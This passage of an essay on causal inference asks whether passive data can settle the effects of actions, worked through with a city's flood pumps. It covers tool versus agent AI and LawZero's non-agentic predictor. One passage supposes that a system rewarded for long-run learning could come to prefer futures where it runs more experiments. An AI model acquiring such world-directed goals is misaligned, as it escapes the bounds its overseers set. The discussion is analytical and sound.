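A planner choosing one policy for everybody can ignore most of this, since both equations predict the same result for any such policy. The difference would matter if the planner could learn more about individuals. A test that revealed U would let the hospital save every patient under the xor equation, by treating only those with U = 0, but would save nobody under the other equation. Trials of the treatment alone give the hospital no reason to favor either equation.

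### Larger networks and longer logs

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a large enough neural network could work out the causal process behind its data. This bears on the objection that a forecaster with two columns of data is too simple an example. Yoshua Bengio, who later founded LawZero, was a coauthor. The paper defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which each equation is a neural network and each background variable is a random number between 0 and 1. It proves that for every structural causal model, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels.

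One network represents hypothesis A perfectly, another represents hypothesis B perfectly, and the two have the same training loss on the flood log. Xia and colleagues prove that the hierarchy theorem also holds for neural causal models. A larger network can only add to the set of models that fit the log. Factors such as the starting weights and the architecture determine which of these models training finds. They therefore act as a prior, though probably nobody chose that prior with pumps in mind. In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues similarly reject the idea that more data, memory and computation would eventually solve every decision problem.

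Xia and colleagues also show how to add the missing assumptions. The user supplies a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects and a dashed, double-headed arrow between variables that share a hidden cause. The algorithm trains two networks to fit the data while respecting the diagram, one making the requested probability as low as possible and the other making it as high as possible. If the two probabilities match, the effect is identifiable and the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, it reports failure. With perfect optimisation and unlimited data, the algorithm returns an answer for exactly those effects that the diagram and the data identify.

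They tested a practical version on eight diagrams, and the data did not identify the effect in four of them. One of those four has the same structure as the flood example, with an arrow from pumps to floods and a hidden cause of both. For do(on), a perfect search on the flood log would give 0.1825 from one network and 0.6825 from the other, so the algorithm would report failure. The method is also hard to scale. Xia and Bareinboim (2024) acknowledge in *Neural Causal Abstractions* that optimisation gets difficult in high dimensions and that the full diagram is hard to specify in some such settings. Video, which many world models learn from, looks like one of those settings.

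All this shows that something is missing from passive data, but not how much. Emadi (2026) measures the missing amount in bits in *The Causal Description Gap*. He takes the shortest computer program that could print all the answers to a class of questions, and examines how much longer it must be to answer the interventional ones too.

His main construction is abstract, but a city with ten pumping stations, ten districts and one main switch can illustrate it. The switch is on for half of all days, and the operators run every station when it is on and none when it is off. A district stays dry only if the switch is on and every station that serves it is running. The log therefore shows only two kinds of day: those when every station runs and every district is dry, and those when no station runs and every district floods. If one station needs repairs, the planner wants to know which districts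 will flood when it stops. The answer depends on which stations serve which districts. There are 10 × 10 = 100 such yes-or-no facts, and the log contains none of them.

With n variables, the gap can grow in proportion to n². Emadi also proves that if every layout is equally likely beforehand, a log of any length contains no information about the layout, so the Bayesian's weights again do not change. In the ten-station city, a learner's chance of getting all the interventional answers right would be at most 2<sup>−100</sup>. For a single station and district, the flood probability with the station shut down is either 1 or 0.5, and the best a learner can do is guess a value in between, with an average error of 0.25. The gap between the results of all possible experiments and the counterfactual answers can also grow in proportion to n².

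Emadi designed these cities to be as uninformative as possible, and real ones should be more informative. His operators always move all the stations together. If stations also broke down now and then, independently of each other and of everything else that causes floods, a learner could gradually work out from the log which districts each one serves. Emadi proves that the gap shrinks to a constant number of bits when the diagram is known, the noise is independent and every combination of values has a positive probability. But in another family of models, which has hidden common causes, the gap grows in proportion to n even when the learner has the diagram.

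### Does nature pick its models at random?

One objection is that "almost all" is relative to a measure over possible models, and the models that describe the real world need not come from a smooth distribution. Such a distribution gives zero probability to any exact relationship, such as one variable copying another, yet engineers build devices meant to copy exactly. A fully deterministic model is also an exception to the theorem, since experiments then settle every counterfactual. Someone who thinks the world is fundamentally deterministic might conclude that the theorem is about the wrong models.

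The objection fails for the question that planners mostly ask, because the theorem's step from observations to interventions holds for every model and needs no measure. It has some force against the step to counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, answer it with a version of the theorem that doesn't use probability over models. They show that the exceptions form a "meager" set, which means in particular that an arbitrarily small change can turn any exception into an ordinary case. It follows that even a scientist who could sample repeatedly from every conceivable experiment would have no series of tests that kept the risk of wrongly declaring an exception below a fixed bound and was sure, in the long run, to recognise a real one. Nature may well follow an exceptional model, but no experiment could verify that it does, or verify any other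 assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual answers in general.

A different objection is that the theorem assumes no causal knowledge, while planners always have some, such as that pumps don't cause rain. Bareinboim and colleagues agree, and say in a footnote that they don't mean the theorem as a general impossibility result. Much of the work in their field is finding assumptions under which passive data do give an answer, sometimes by adjusting for recorded confounders. For example, Ibeling and Icard mention that passive data determine the whole model if all the equations are linear, the noise is not bell-shaped and there are no hidden common causes.

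Time stamps on the flood log would not distinguish hypothesis A from hypothesis B, because the pumps start before the streets flood under both. Someone who understands pumps can exclude B, but the log contains no information about how pumps work.

The theorem implies only that some interventional questions are left open. Passive data can still be a good guide to what happens if current practice continues. The flood log, for example, shows that if the city left the operators alone, floods would occur on about 27% of days. If the operators had run the pumps every day, the log would give the exact risk under do(on) but no information about the risk under do(off).

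These replies leave a narrower claim, which is that when the data don't identify the effect of an action, a definite answer has to come from somewhere else, such as a textbook, a diagram, a prior or an accident of training. Bengio and colleagues could accept this, since their design relies on causal hypotheses and a very broad dataset, not on a log of pumps and floods. The two sides still disagree about whether those sources supply the right assumptions reliably enough without anybody writing them down.

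If the assumptions are written down in a diagram, an engineer can object that the outfall is missing. The algorithm of Xia and colleagues can also report failure, so the user learns that the data and the diagram did not settle the question. A posterior average, however, is always a number. The 0.267 that the Bayesian reports for do(on) looks as precise as a figure from a thousand trial runs, though the relative weight of the two hypotheses came entirely from the prior. The planner could find this out by asking for the answer under several priors, or under each surviving hypothesis separately (here 0.225 and 0.365).

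## The view that a useful model has to experiment

Asking for the answer under each hypothesis tells the planner what the disagreement is about, but only a test of the pumps would settle it. On the most demanding of the three views, planners are usually in this position, and a model that never tests anything is of limited use to them. Duraisamy (2025) defends a strong version of this view in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*. He argues that larger models trained on static data still learn only correlations, and that a system can learn the effects of intervening in the world only by interacting with it or with a reliable causal model. A planner that has such a causal model can simulate the experiment, but it has to get the model first.

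### Tool AI and agent AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. It criticised the institute, a charity working on the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. In his account, both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given an existing data set. A tool then displays the calculation, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate calculating from acting, so he expected that even very capable AI could run as a tool.

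Karnofsky had met the objection that a system may need more data to score the options well, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that a tool takes its data set, D, as fixed. It might have a short list of safe, predetermined ways to look things up. Beyond that, it can output recommendations for what data to collect, with reasons. People could later drop particular steps of their review, one domain at a time, once experience had shown that the tool's proposals worked as intended.

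The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a tool will be less intelligent than an agent, as well as less convenient, because methods for learning which actions to take can also learn which data to collect. A tool only gives "its best guess on the static current dataset". A trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients needed by a trial of fixed size. On one toy problem, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows with 1/ε for a passive learner, but only with log(1/ε) for a program that chooses which examples to have labelled. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the program needs roughly ten labels instead of a thousand.

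Gwern also argues that records of routine use don't show what the worst mistakes lead to, because the people who produce the records know what they are doing and avoid those mistakes. More records of the same kind won't help the tool much. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games didn't contain.

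These arguments mix two problems, learning efficiently from data and getting data that is missing. Choosing examples well saves data and computing time, but every row of the flood log is equally probable under hypotheses A and B, so no selection of rows can show which is correct. Most of the "actions" on Gwern's list, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or how fast to learn, happen inside the computer. Only actions in the outside world produce the kind of data that the flood log lacks.

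Schulte and Poupart (2024) explain in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that a learner that acts for itself has access to whatever influenced its choice, so no hidden factor can influence both the choice and the result. The conditional probabilities it learns from its own exploration therefore also describe the effects of its actions. This isn't guaranteed when a learner relies on someone else's records. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings that omit the tail light of the car in front, which the human drivers were reacting to.

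On this account, the learner needs to see what the person who acted saw, and acting for itself is only one way to do that. AlphaGo could learn from people's games because both players see the whole board. The pump operators could work out the right numbers from experience because they saw the rain. If they forgot the rain and remembered only pumps and floods, they would draw the wrong conclusions from their own experience, just as the forecaster does from the log. Schulte and Poupart also show that even a learner that acts for itself can't answer strict counterfactual questions from conditional probabilities alone.

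Gwern gives a quick proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can stop acting where acting doesn't help. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop, and must plan far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. Exploration also has drawbacks, and for the pumps one can calculate whether the benefits outweigh them.

### What a trial of the pumps is worth

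Take a planner with a weight of 0.7 on hypothesis A (the pumps help) and 0.3 on hypothesis B (the pumps cause floods). If it has to act now, it runs the pumps at a flood risk of 0.267. If it could learn the true hypothesis first, it would run the pumps under A and switch them off under B:

0.7 × 0.225 + 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.2085

The difference, 0.0585, is about 21 floods a year. It equals the probability that the planner is making the wrong choice, 0.3, multiplied by what that mistake costs, 0.365 − 0.17. Other weights give other values:

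| Weight on A | Best action now | Flood risk, acting now | Flood risk, learning the truth first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Run the pumps | 0.239 | 0.2195 | 0.0195 |
| 0.7 | Run the pumps | 0.267 | 0.2085 | 0.0585 |
| 0.3 | Switch them off | 0.254 | 0.1865 | 0.0675 |

The difference peaks at about 0.104, when the weight on A is about 46% and the planner has no reason to prefer either action. It falls to zero when the planner is certain.

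A real trial is slower and less conclusive. A one-day trial would be useless, because no result could lower the planner's probability for hypothesis A from 70% to below 46%. Suppose the city leaves the pumps off for 20 days, whatever the weather, and counts the floods. Hypothesis A predicts nine on average and hypothesis B predicts 3.4. By Bayes' rule, the planner should leave the pumps off for good after five floods or fewer, and run them after six or more. The planner would then choose wrongly about 6% of the time if A is true and 11% if B is true. The expected daily flood risk after the trial is about 0.224, which is roughly three quarters of the possible improvement. The trial also causes about two extra floods, 20 × (0.366 − 0.267), but the lower risk afterward offsets them in about 46 days.

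The planner could also run the pumps every day and count the days with floods. Hypothesis A predicts floods on 22.5% of those days and hypothesis B on 36.5%. This approach requires no change to the planner's original plan, but it takes about four times as long to provide as much evidence.

So a planner that acts on a policy and records the results is experimenting, even if it doesn't intend to. But in this example, it can learn about one action from the results of the other only because each hypothesis links the two. Without that link, running the pumps for years would establish the risk under do(on), but the risk under do(off) could still be anywhere between 0.085 and 0.585, the range that the original log allows. A city that always ran its pumps might therefore never learn that it should switch them off.

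### How many experiments it takes

Planners usually face more than two variables. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, showed that for any N above 2, N − 1 experiments are always enough to find every direct causal link if each experiment can randomise at most one variable. In the worst case, all N − 1 are needed. Passive observation, in which nothing is randomised, counts as an experiment.

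An experiment that randomises one variable, X, shows which other variables respond to X. The associations among the other variables show which of them are directly linked, though not always in which direction. Once the researcher has randomised all but one of the variables, each in its own experiment, the direction of every link is known. The more obvious method, varying one thing while holding everything else constant, scales badly. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, it could take 295,245 experiments, whereas randomising one gene at a time takes nine. A learner that chooses each experiment based on earlier results still needs N − 1 experiments for N variables in the worst case, although it may need fewer on average.

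Researchers need fewer experiments if each one can randomise several variables at once. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) shows that log<sub>2</sub>(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are then sufficient for N variables, and in the worst case necessary. To find the direction of a link between two variables, some experiment has to randomise one of them and not the other. One way to arrange this is to give each variable a different binary number and have each experiment randomise the variables that have a 1 in a particular position. Any two numbers differ in at least one position, so every pair gets its test, and one round of passive observation then shows which pairs are linked. A system of 1,000 variables needs ten experiments, compared with 999 if the researcher can randomise only one variable at a time.

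Both results count experiments, not days or patients, and assume that each experiment provides perfect data. They also assume no feedback loops and no hidden common causes, so they don't apply to a flood log that omits rain. The 2004 paper gives no bound for systems with hidden causes, except that they generally need more than N − 1 experiments. In the later paper, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments on single variables, or 2 log<sub>2</sub>(N) experiments on several at once, would always be enough for such systems.

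A planner can often manage with fewer experiments, because it doesn't need the whole diagram. One trial that randomises the pumps measures their effect on floods, even if there are hidden causes. In the ten-station city from the previous section, the log contained none of the 100 facts about which stations serve which districts. Shutting down one station a day, with all the others running, would reveal all 100 in ten days. Ten days is the minimum, since each day provides at most ten yes-or-no observations. A little experimenting can replace an unlimited amount of passive data. This is the best argument for the view that a useful model has to experiment, although it doesn't establish who has to run the experiments.

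### Competent agents contain models

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind prove two theorems that connect agency and causal knowledge more directly. They consider an agent that makes good decisions even after somebody has intervened in its environment. They show that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, someone who knew the agent's best decision under every intervention in a large class could reconstruct the causal model, both diagram and probabilities, of everything that affects the agent's success. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the reconstruction has a small error proportional to the shortfall.

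The proof works by finding the point where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a resident can move a car uphill at a cost of 30, or risk losing 100 if the street floods. Moving the car is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 0.3. The resident hears that the pumps will be off and that somebody will, with probability p, put up a barrier that keeps the street dry. If the resident stops moving the car once p exceeds one third, an observer can solve (1 − ⅓) × q = 0.3 to find that q, the flood probability under do(off), is 0.45. A resident who believed hypothesis B would never have moved the car.

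The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts, diagnoses or moving a car, so it doesn't cover the city's decision about its pumps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treat agents whose actions do change the world, but they assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, follows fixed probabilities, and always allows the agent to get from any state to any other.

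In their setting, the agent receives goals that can require up to n steps in sequence. Its success rate on each must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. Let P be the probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, this comes to 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.1 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. The estimate comes from asking the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a stalled pump restarts with some unknown probability. The agent must commit to seeing either at most k successful restarts in n attempts or more than k. A competent agent chooses whichever is likelier, so the k at which it switches, divided by n, is close to the restart probability.

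Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent put no useful limits on the probabilities. A planner that looks only one day ahead needs to know that running the pumps is better than leaving them off, but not by how much. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. Random choice makes the estimate less accurate, and the proof then requires δ to be below one half. He also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

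These proofs all start with a competent agent and show that its behaviour encodes a model, so anyone who builds such an agent has in effect built a model as well. They don't show that anything containing a model must be an agent. The procedure for extracting the model produces a list of probabilities, which has no goals, and a planner could consult that list without using the agent it came from.

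The theorems also don't specify how the agent got its model. It might have experimented, read a textbook, or started out with the right assumptions. If anything, the 2024 theorem extends the causal inference researchers' argument to agents, as Richens and Everitt recognise. If the training data don't determine the causal relations that a task depends on, no agent trained only on those data is guaranteed to adapt to every change in them.

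### Does experimenting need an agent?

One reply to Gwern is that people can run the experiments. Karnofsky's tool allows for this, since it can recommend a trial and leave the decision to its users. Gwern's remark that new data will mostly repeat the old doesn't apply to a trial designed to fill a gap in the existing data. We can better see how much of the work needs an agent by considering three steps separately: choosing an experiment, performing it and learning from the result.

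Choosing the pump trial took a few lines of arithmetic. It required the probability of each result under each hypothesis, which a predictor without goals can provide. It also required a preference for fewer floods, but that preference is the city's and can be written into a short program that anybody can read. Ranking experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty doesn't require that preference. But a system whose training rewards it for how much it learns over the long run could come to prefer futures in which it gets to run more experiments, which is a goal about the world.

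Running the trial requires only a coin to choose the pump settings and a switch to apply them. A goal can do harm here, because an operator who wants to prevent floods will be tempted to run the pumps on the worst days regardless of the coin. The weather would then influence the pumps again and confound the results. Learning from the trial is ordinary prediction on a longer log, with a note that the settings were chosen by coin flip. LawZero's design allows this, because new results can be added to the dataset for a later training run.

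So experimenting doesn't require a single system that both has goals and acts on them. The rest of Gwern's case is mostly about speed and cost. He points out that if people account for half the time a process takes, no improvement in the machine can make the process more than twice as fast. A robot arm learning to grip has to make a long series of attempts, each building on the last, and nobody could approve them one by one. The pump experiments have to wait for rain, so a day of human review hardly matters. The pressure to remove people from the process should therefore be strongest where experiments are quick and cheap. Karnofsky's own plan to drop review steps as trust grows would also gradually make a tool more like an agent.

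Laboratory work in 2026 falls somewhere between the two. Google has connected an AI agent to a liquid-handling robot, according to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* ("AI agent autonomously completes closed-loop wet-lab test"; 张, 2026). The agent designs molecules, plans an experiment, reads the results and revises its designs for the next round. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the agent identified some molecules as improvements, but an experiment with a control showed that they did not really recognise the target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

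This is the flood log's problem on a small scale. The first results fitted two explanations, and a further test ruled out the more favourable one. But people still reviewed the molecular sequences, checked the plans and supervised the robot, and Google describes the system as a research prototype. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, would leave more to people, with scientists choosing which experiments to pursue and the AI keeping a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it. They describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as still "often anecdotal". Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, so having people choose them adds relatively little to the time they take.

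### The cost of not seeking a test

LawZero has decided that its system should not seek tests that would decide between competing theories. Fornasiere and colleagues consider two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their system would average over the two. It would have no goal of settling the question by intervening in the world, and users could not give it one. Fornasiere and colleagues note that real-world experiments can do harm even when they are very informative. The two extra floods in the pump trial are a mild example of such harm.

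Averaging is valid, and at a weight of 0.7 on hypothesis A it leads to the right choice for today. But if nobody else runs a test or keeps count of the floods, the city will continue to have up to 0.0585 more floods a day than it would if it knew which hypothesis was right. Training the predictor better on the same data won't reduce that excess.

The averages also don't show whether a test would be worthwhile. Suppose every hypothesis agreed that the flood risk was 0.267 with the pumps on and 0.366 with them off. The system would report the same two numbers as before, even though a trial would have no value. To tell these cases apart, the planner has to think of asking further questions, such as how likely five or fewer floods would be in 20 days without pumps, and what the risk under do(on) would be given that result. These are ordinary questions about probabilities, and answering them seems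 consistent with LawZero's principle.

A simple program could go through a list of possible trials and query the predictor about each. This would recover most of what the city loses, without giving the predictor any stake in the results. It would also bring back Bengio's worry about searching hard for options that score well, since the program might rank a trial highly only because the predictor is wrong about it. If the predictor is wrong about what the trial would reveal, the city wastes a few weeks and gets data that may expose the mistake. If it is wrong about how much damage the trial would do, the city finds out when the damage happens, so people have most reason to check that estimate before they approve a trial.

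## Assumptions under which passive data do give an answer

A 20-day trial of the pumps leads to about two extra floods. The city can avoid them if it can work out the answer from its existing log and something it already knows. Epidemiologists and economists often have to work this way, because they can't randomise smoking or interest rates. They make an assumption instead of randomising, and the methods below differ mainly in that assumption.

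### Adjusting for the rain

Suppose the log does have a column for rain. The planner can then use the adjustment formula, which takes the flood probability in each kind of weather and weights it by how common that weather is overall:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) × P(y | x, r)

In the pump example, this calculation gave 0.225 for do(on) and 0.45 for do(off), so the planner gets the right numbers without anyone experimenting on the pumps. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives three conditions under which a world model's action-conditioned predictions have this causal meaning. An action must have the same result when someone sets it from outside as it does in the records (consistency). Every action must have some chance of occurring in every situation (positivity). The third condition is that either somebody randomised the actions or nothing outside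 the model's state influences both the action and the outcome.

Positivity fails if careful operators *always* pump in heavy rain, because the log then contains no days of heavy rain with the pumps off. The planner can still calculate 0.225 for do(on), but the formula for do(off) becomes 0.5 × ? + 0.5 × 0.1, which could be anything from 0.05 to 0.55. A longer log would not include the missing days either. A neural network trained on the log would still return a probability for heavy rain without pumps, but that number would depend on how the network extrapolates.

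Rain may not be the only confounder. If the operators switch the pumps off when something blocks the outfall, the log needs a column for blockages too. But adjusting for every available column is unsafe, so choosing the columns requires knowing what causes what. Suppose the log also gives the depth of water in the drains, which the pumps reduce. Among days with the same depth, floods may be about equally common whether or not the pumps ran, so adjusting for depth would hide most of the benefit of pumping.

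### When nobody recorded the rain

The front-door formula can do without the rain if the log contains a step between the pumps and the floods. Suppose a gauge shows whether water is flowing out through the outfall. It flows on 75% of days with the pumps on (on the others, debris clogs them) and on 25% of days with the pumps off, when a low tide drains the canal anyway. These flood probabilities are consistent with the original log:

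| | Pumps on | Pumps off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flowing | 0.1825 | 0.0425 | 0.1125 |
| No flow | 0.9125 | 0.2125 | 0.5625 |

The formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>m</sub> P(m | x) × Σ<sub>x′</sub> P(x′) × P(y | x′, m)

where m is the state of the flow. The inner sum gives the effect of the flow on floods. Comparing days with the same pump setting removes the influence of rain, and averaging over the two settings, each of which occurs on half of days, gives the last column. The outer sum applies the effect of the pumps on the flow:

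P(flood | do(on)) = 0.75 × 0.1125 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.225

P(flood | do(off)) = 0.25 × 0.1125 + 0.75 × 0.5625 = 0.45

This requires that the pumps affect floods only by moving water out, and that rain affects the flow only through the operators' decisions. The second condition is doubtful for real pumps, because heavy rain washes debris into them.

Another option is an instrument, something that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose power cuts stop the pumps on scattered days, whatever the rain. The weather on those days is the usual mix, so floods occur on 45% of them, which is the risk under do(off). On the remaining days the operators work as usual and floods occur on 26.75%. The standard calculation divides the difference in floods by the difference in pumping:

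(0.2675 − 0.45) / (0.5 − 0) = −0.365

Yet the average effect of pumping is 0.225 − 0.45 = −0.225. The instrument gives the effect on days when the operators would have pumped, which are mostly days of heavy rain. On those days pumping lowers the risk from 73% to 36.5%, an effect of −0.365. The two effects would be equal if pumping worked equally well in all weather. So the power cuts show that shutting the pumps down would be a mistake, but not whether the city should also run them on days of light rain.

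One weakness of relying on power cuts is that storms cause them. If every cut came in heavy rain, 80% of the days with cuts would flood, and the planner would greatly overestimate the risk of switching the pumps off. A cut might also disable the floodgates. Economists who use policy shocks as instruments have to rule out similar problems.

Each of these methods relies on a causal diagram, or part of one. Pearl's do-calculus applies to causal diagrams in general. It has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), and it is complete, meaning that if the diagram and the passive data determine an effect, some sequence of the rules turns it into a formula without do(). If no sequence works, the diagram and passive data aren't enough to determine the effect, although other knowledge might help. For example, the diagram for the power cuts has an arrow from cuts to pumps but doesn't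 include the fact that a cut always stops them, so the do-calculus alone can't derive the 45%.

### Assumptions about the equations

Someone still has to supply the diagram. Passive data can provide part of it through statistical independences, but these leave some arrows undetermined, as with the rumour that might have started with either Xavier or Yann. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews methods that recover more of the diagram from the data by restricting the form of the equations.

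One such restriction is that every equation is linear, with independent noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose a river rises by 1 cm for each centimetre of rain, plus some inflow from upstream. The rain and the inflow are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 cm. The inflow is the noise in this equation, and its spread is the same however much it rains. But the spread of possible rainfall depends on the river's rise. If the river rose by 1 cm, there was at most 1 cm of rain, but if it rose by 10 cm, there could have been any amount from 0 to 10 cm. An equation that produced the rain from the river's rise would therefore need noise that depended on the rise, which the assumption forbids, so the arrow must go from rain to river.

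If rain and inflow had bell-shaped distributions, the equation would fit equally well in both directions. Even then, additive-noise methods can often identify the causal direction if the relationship is curved. They fit a curve in each direction and check whether the errors are independent of the supposed cause. Ni points out that predictive accuracy does not reveal the causal direction, because a regression in the wrong direction may predict well.

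Hidden common causes and measurement error can invalidate these arguments. If the noise is nearly Gaussian, a sample of ordinary size contains too little information to determine the causal direction, and a poorly fitted curve can make the correct direction look wrong. Another method assumes that all the noise terms have equal variance, and changing the units of one variable can violate this assumption.

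None of this helps with the flood log. Ni's review shows how to write equations with independent noise in either direction for any table of two yes-or-no variables, and the log also doesn't record the rain.

### Data from more than one city

A log from a second city can provide information that a longer log from the first cannot. Suppose the second city has the same drains, pumps and operating rule, but heavy rain on 80% of days. Floods occur there on 39.1% of days with the pumps on and 31.5% with them off, compared with 36.5% and 17% in the first city. Under hypothesis B, in which the pumps cause the floods and rain plays no part, these percentages should be the same in both cities. The second log therefore counts against hypothesis B, even though neither log records rain and nobody has run a trial.

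*Invariant causal prediction*, one of the methods in Ni's review, tests every set of recorded variables to see whether the outcome's relationship to that set is the same in all environments. It discards the sets that fail and reports only the variables that belong to every remaining set. With tests at the 5% level, the chance that it reports any variable that isn't a direct cause is at most 5%.

However, the method can miss real causes. Suppose both cities record rain. Pumps alone fail the test, and rain and pumps together pass. But rain alone also passes, because in both cities floods occur on 44% of days with heavy rain and 9.5% of days with light rain. The method therefore reports rain but not pumps. Adding a third city where the operators pump on half of all days regardless of weather would fix this. Floods would occur there on 60% of days with heavy rain, so rain alone would fail the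 test.

So the method works only if the cities differ in the right ways and the flood equation is the same in all of them. If the third city has wider drains, even the correct set of causes will fail the test.

### What the data allow without assumptions

If none of these assumptions is believable, the log still limits the answer. Floods with the pumps on make up 18.25% of all days. Had the pumps run every day, those floods would still have happened. The other half of days, when the pumps were off, might all have flooded or all have stayed dry. The same reasoning applies to switching the pumps off, so

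0.1825 ≤ P(flood | do(on)) ≤ 0.6825

0.085 ≤ P(flood | do(off)) ≤ 0.585

and the effect of pumping on the flood risk lies between 0.1825 − 0.585 = −0.4025 and 0.6825 − 0.085 = +0.5975. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, credit James Robins, Charles Manski and Judea Pearl with showing that such bounds are possible.

With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the effect always has width 1 and includes zero, so without assumptions these bounds can never show which action is better. They can still refute a consultant's promise that daily pumping will cut floods to 10% of days.

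A cautious planner can also use these bounds to choose the policy with the best worst case. Running the pumps every day could mean floods on up to 68.25% of days, and never running them could mean floods on up to 58.5%. Leaving the operators in charge means floods on about 27% of days, according to the log, so a cautious planner would choose that. The city would miss out on the drop to 22.5% that daily pumping would bring, or about 15 fewer floods a year, but this is still a better result than switching the pumps off because of a misread forecast.

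The range for an action is as wide as the share of days on which people did something else. If the operators pumped on 95% of days, the range for the risk would be 5 percentage points wide under do(on) and 95 points wide under do(off). So bounds are most useful for policies close to current practice.

Bellot and colleagues find a similar pattern when they use bounds to predict an AI system's decisions in new conditions. In their example, a medical AI knows the exact effects of two treatments, and its patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. An observer of the AI's past behaviour can't rule out either treatment as its next choice. Data from several environments can narrow the bounds. But an observer who knows only that some mechanism will change, and not how, can't rule out any decision.

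A modest assumption can make the bounds much more useful. Suppose an engineer is sure that pumping never causes a flood that would not otherwise have happened. Then pumping every day can't be worse than the operators' 26.75%, and never pumping can't be better:

0.1825 ≤ P(flood | do(on)) ≤ 0.2675 ≤ P(flood | do(off)) ≤ 0.585

That is enough to choose do(on) without knowing anything about the rain. The assumption would be false if pumping sometimes forced water back up through the drains.

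### Finding the variables first

All these formulas assume that variables such as "rain" and "pumps" are already labelled in the data. A model trained on video from a street camera receives only pixels, so it has to find the variables before it can adjust for them. Text contains words for the variables, but a model still has to identify that "the station was running" and "pumps on" describe the same state. *Causal representation learning* studies when a model can recover such hidden variables and, usually, how they affect one another.

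Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a method that turns each video frame into a short list of numbers. Training pushes neighbouring frames towards similar lists, while keeping the lists as a whole spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Let z be the true hidden variables, independent and Gaussian, and suppose they change from one frame to the next by

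z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × η

where η is fresh noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. A learned number that is linear in z has a correlation of ρ between frames. Any squared component has a correlation of only ρ², and any cubed component ρ³, so training favours the linear solution. The best possible result is a rotation of z. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class of worlds with independent hidden variables, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee.

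Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian process, the learned numbers accounted for 95% of the variation in the angles. On recordings of a trained program moving the arm towards goals, the overall match never exceeded 50%. That is a bad sign for passive data, most of which come from people pursuing goals. They recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk, which means somebody has to move the arm for that purpose.

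A model that recovers the hidden variables only up to a rotation can still mislead a planner. Suppose its two learned numbers are (rain + pumping)/√2 and (rain − pumping)/√2. It can predict floods as well as a model that learned rain and pumping separately, because the two numbers determine both quantities. But a planner that raises only the first number is imagining more pumping *and* more rain. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows how to undo the rotation if no two hidden variables affect exactly the same set of observed variables (here, pixels) and their effects don't cancel. The method looks for the rotation in which each learned variable affects as few pixels as possible. This recovers the individual variables, but not their order or signs.

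DSReg has to start from a representation that is already correct up to a rotation, and the theorem that provides one assumes the variables are independent. Rain and pumping are far from independent in the flood log, which is why the log was misleading.

Other results allow the hidden variables to influence one another. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) recovers the whole causal diagram from several environments without knowing what changed between them. For three variables with a direct causal link between every pair, its conditions require at least sixteen sufficiently different environments. It also assumes continuous variables, Gaussian noise and images that fully determine the hidden variables, so it doesn't cover causes outside the frame. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) covers discrete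 variables, which are more like pump settings. It proves that a single passive dataset is generally enough if each observed variable depends on only a few hidden ones, among other restrictions. According to the survey in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is sufficient for linear models and, in the worst case, necessary.

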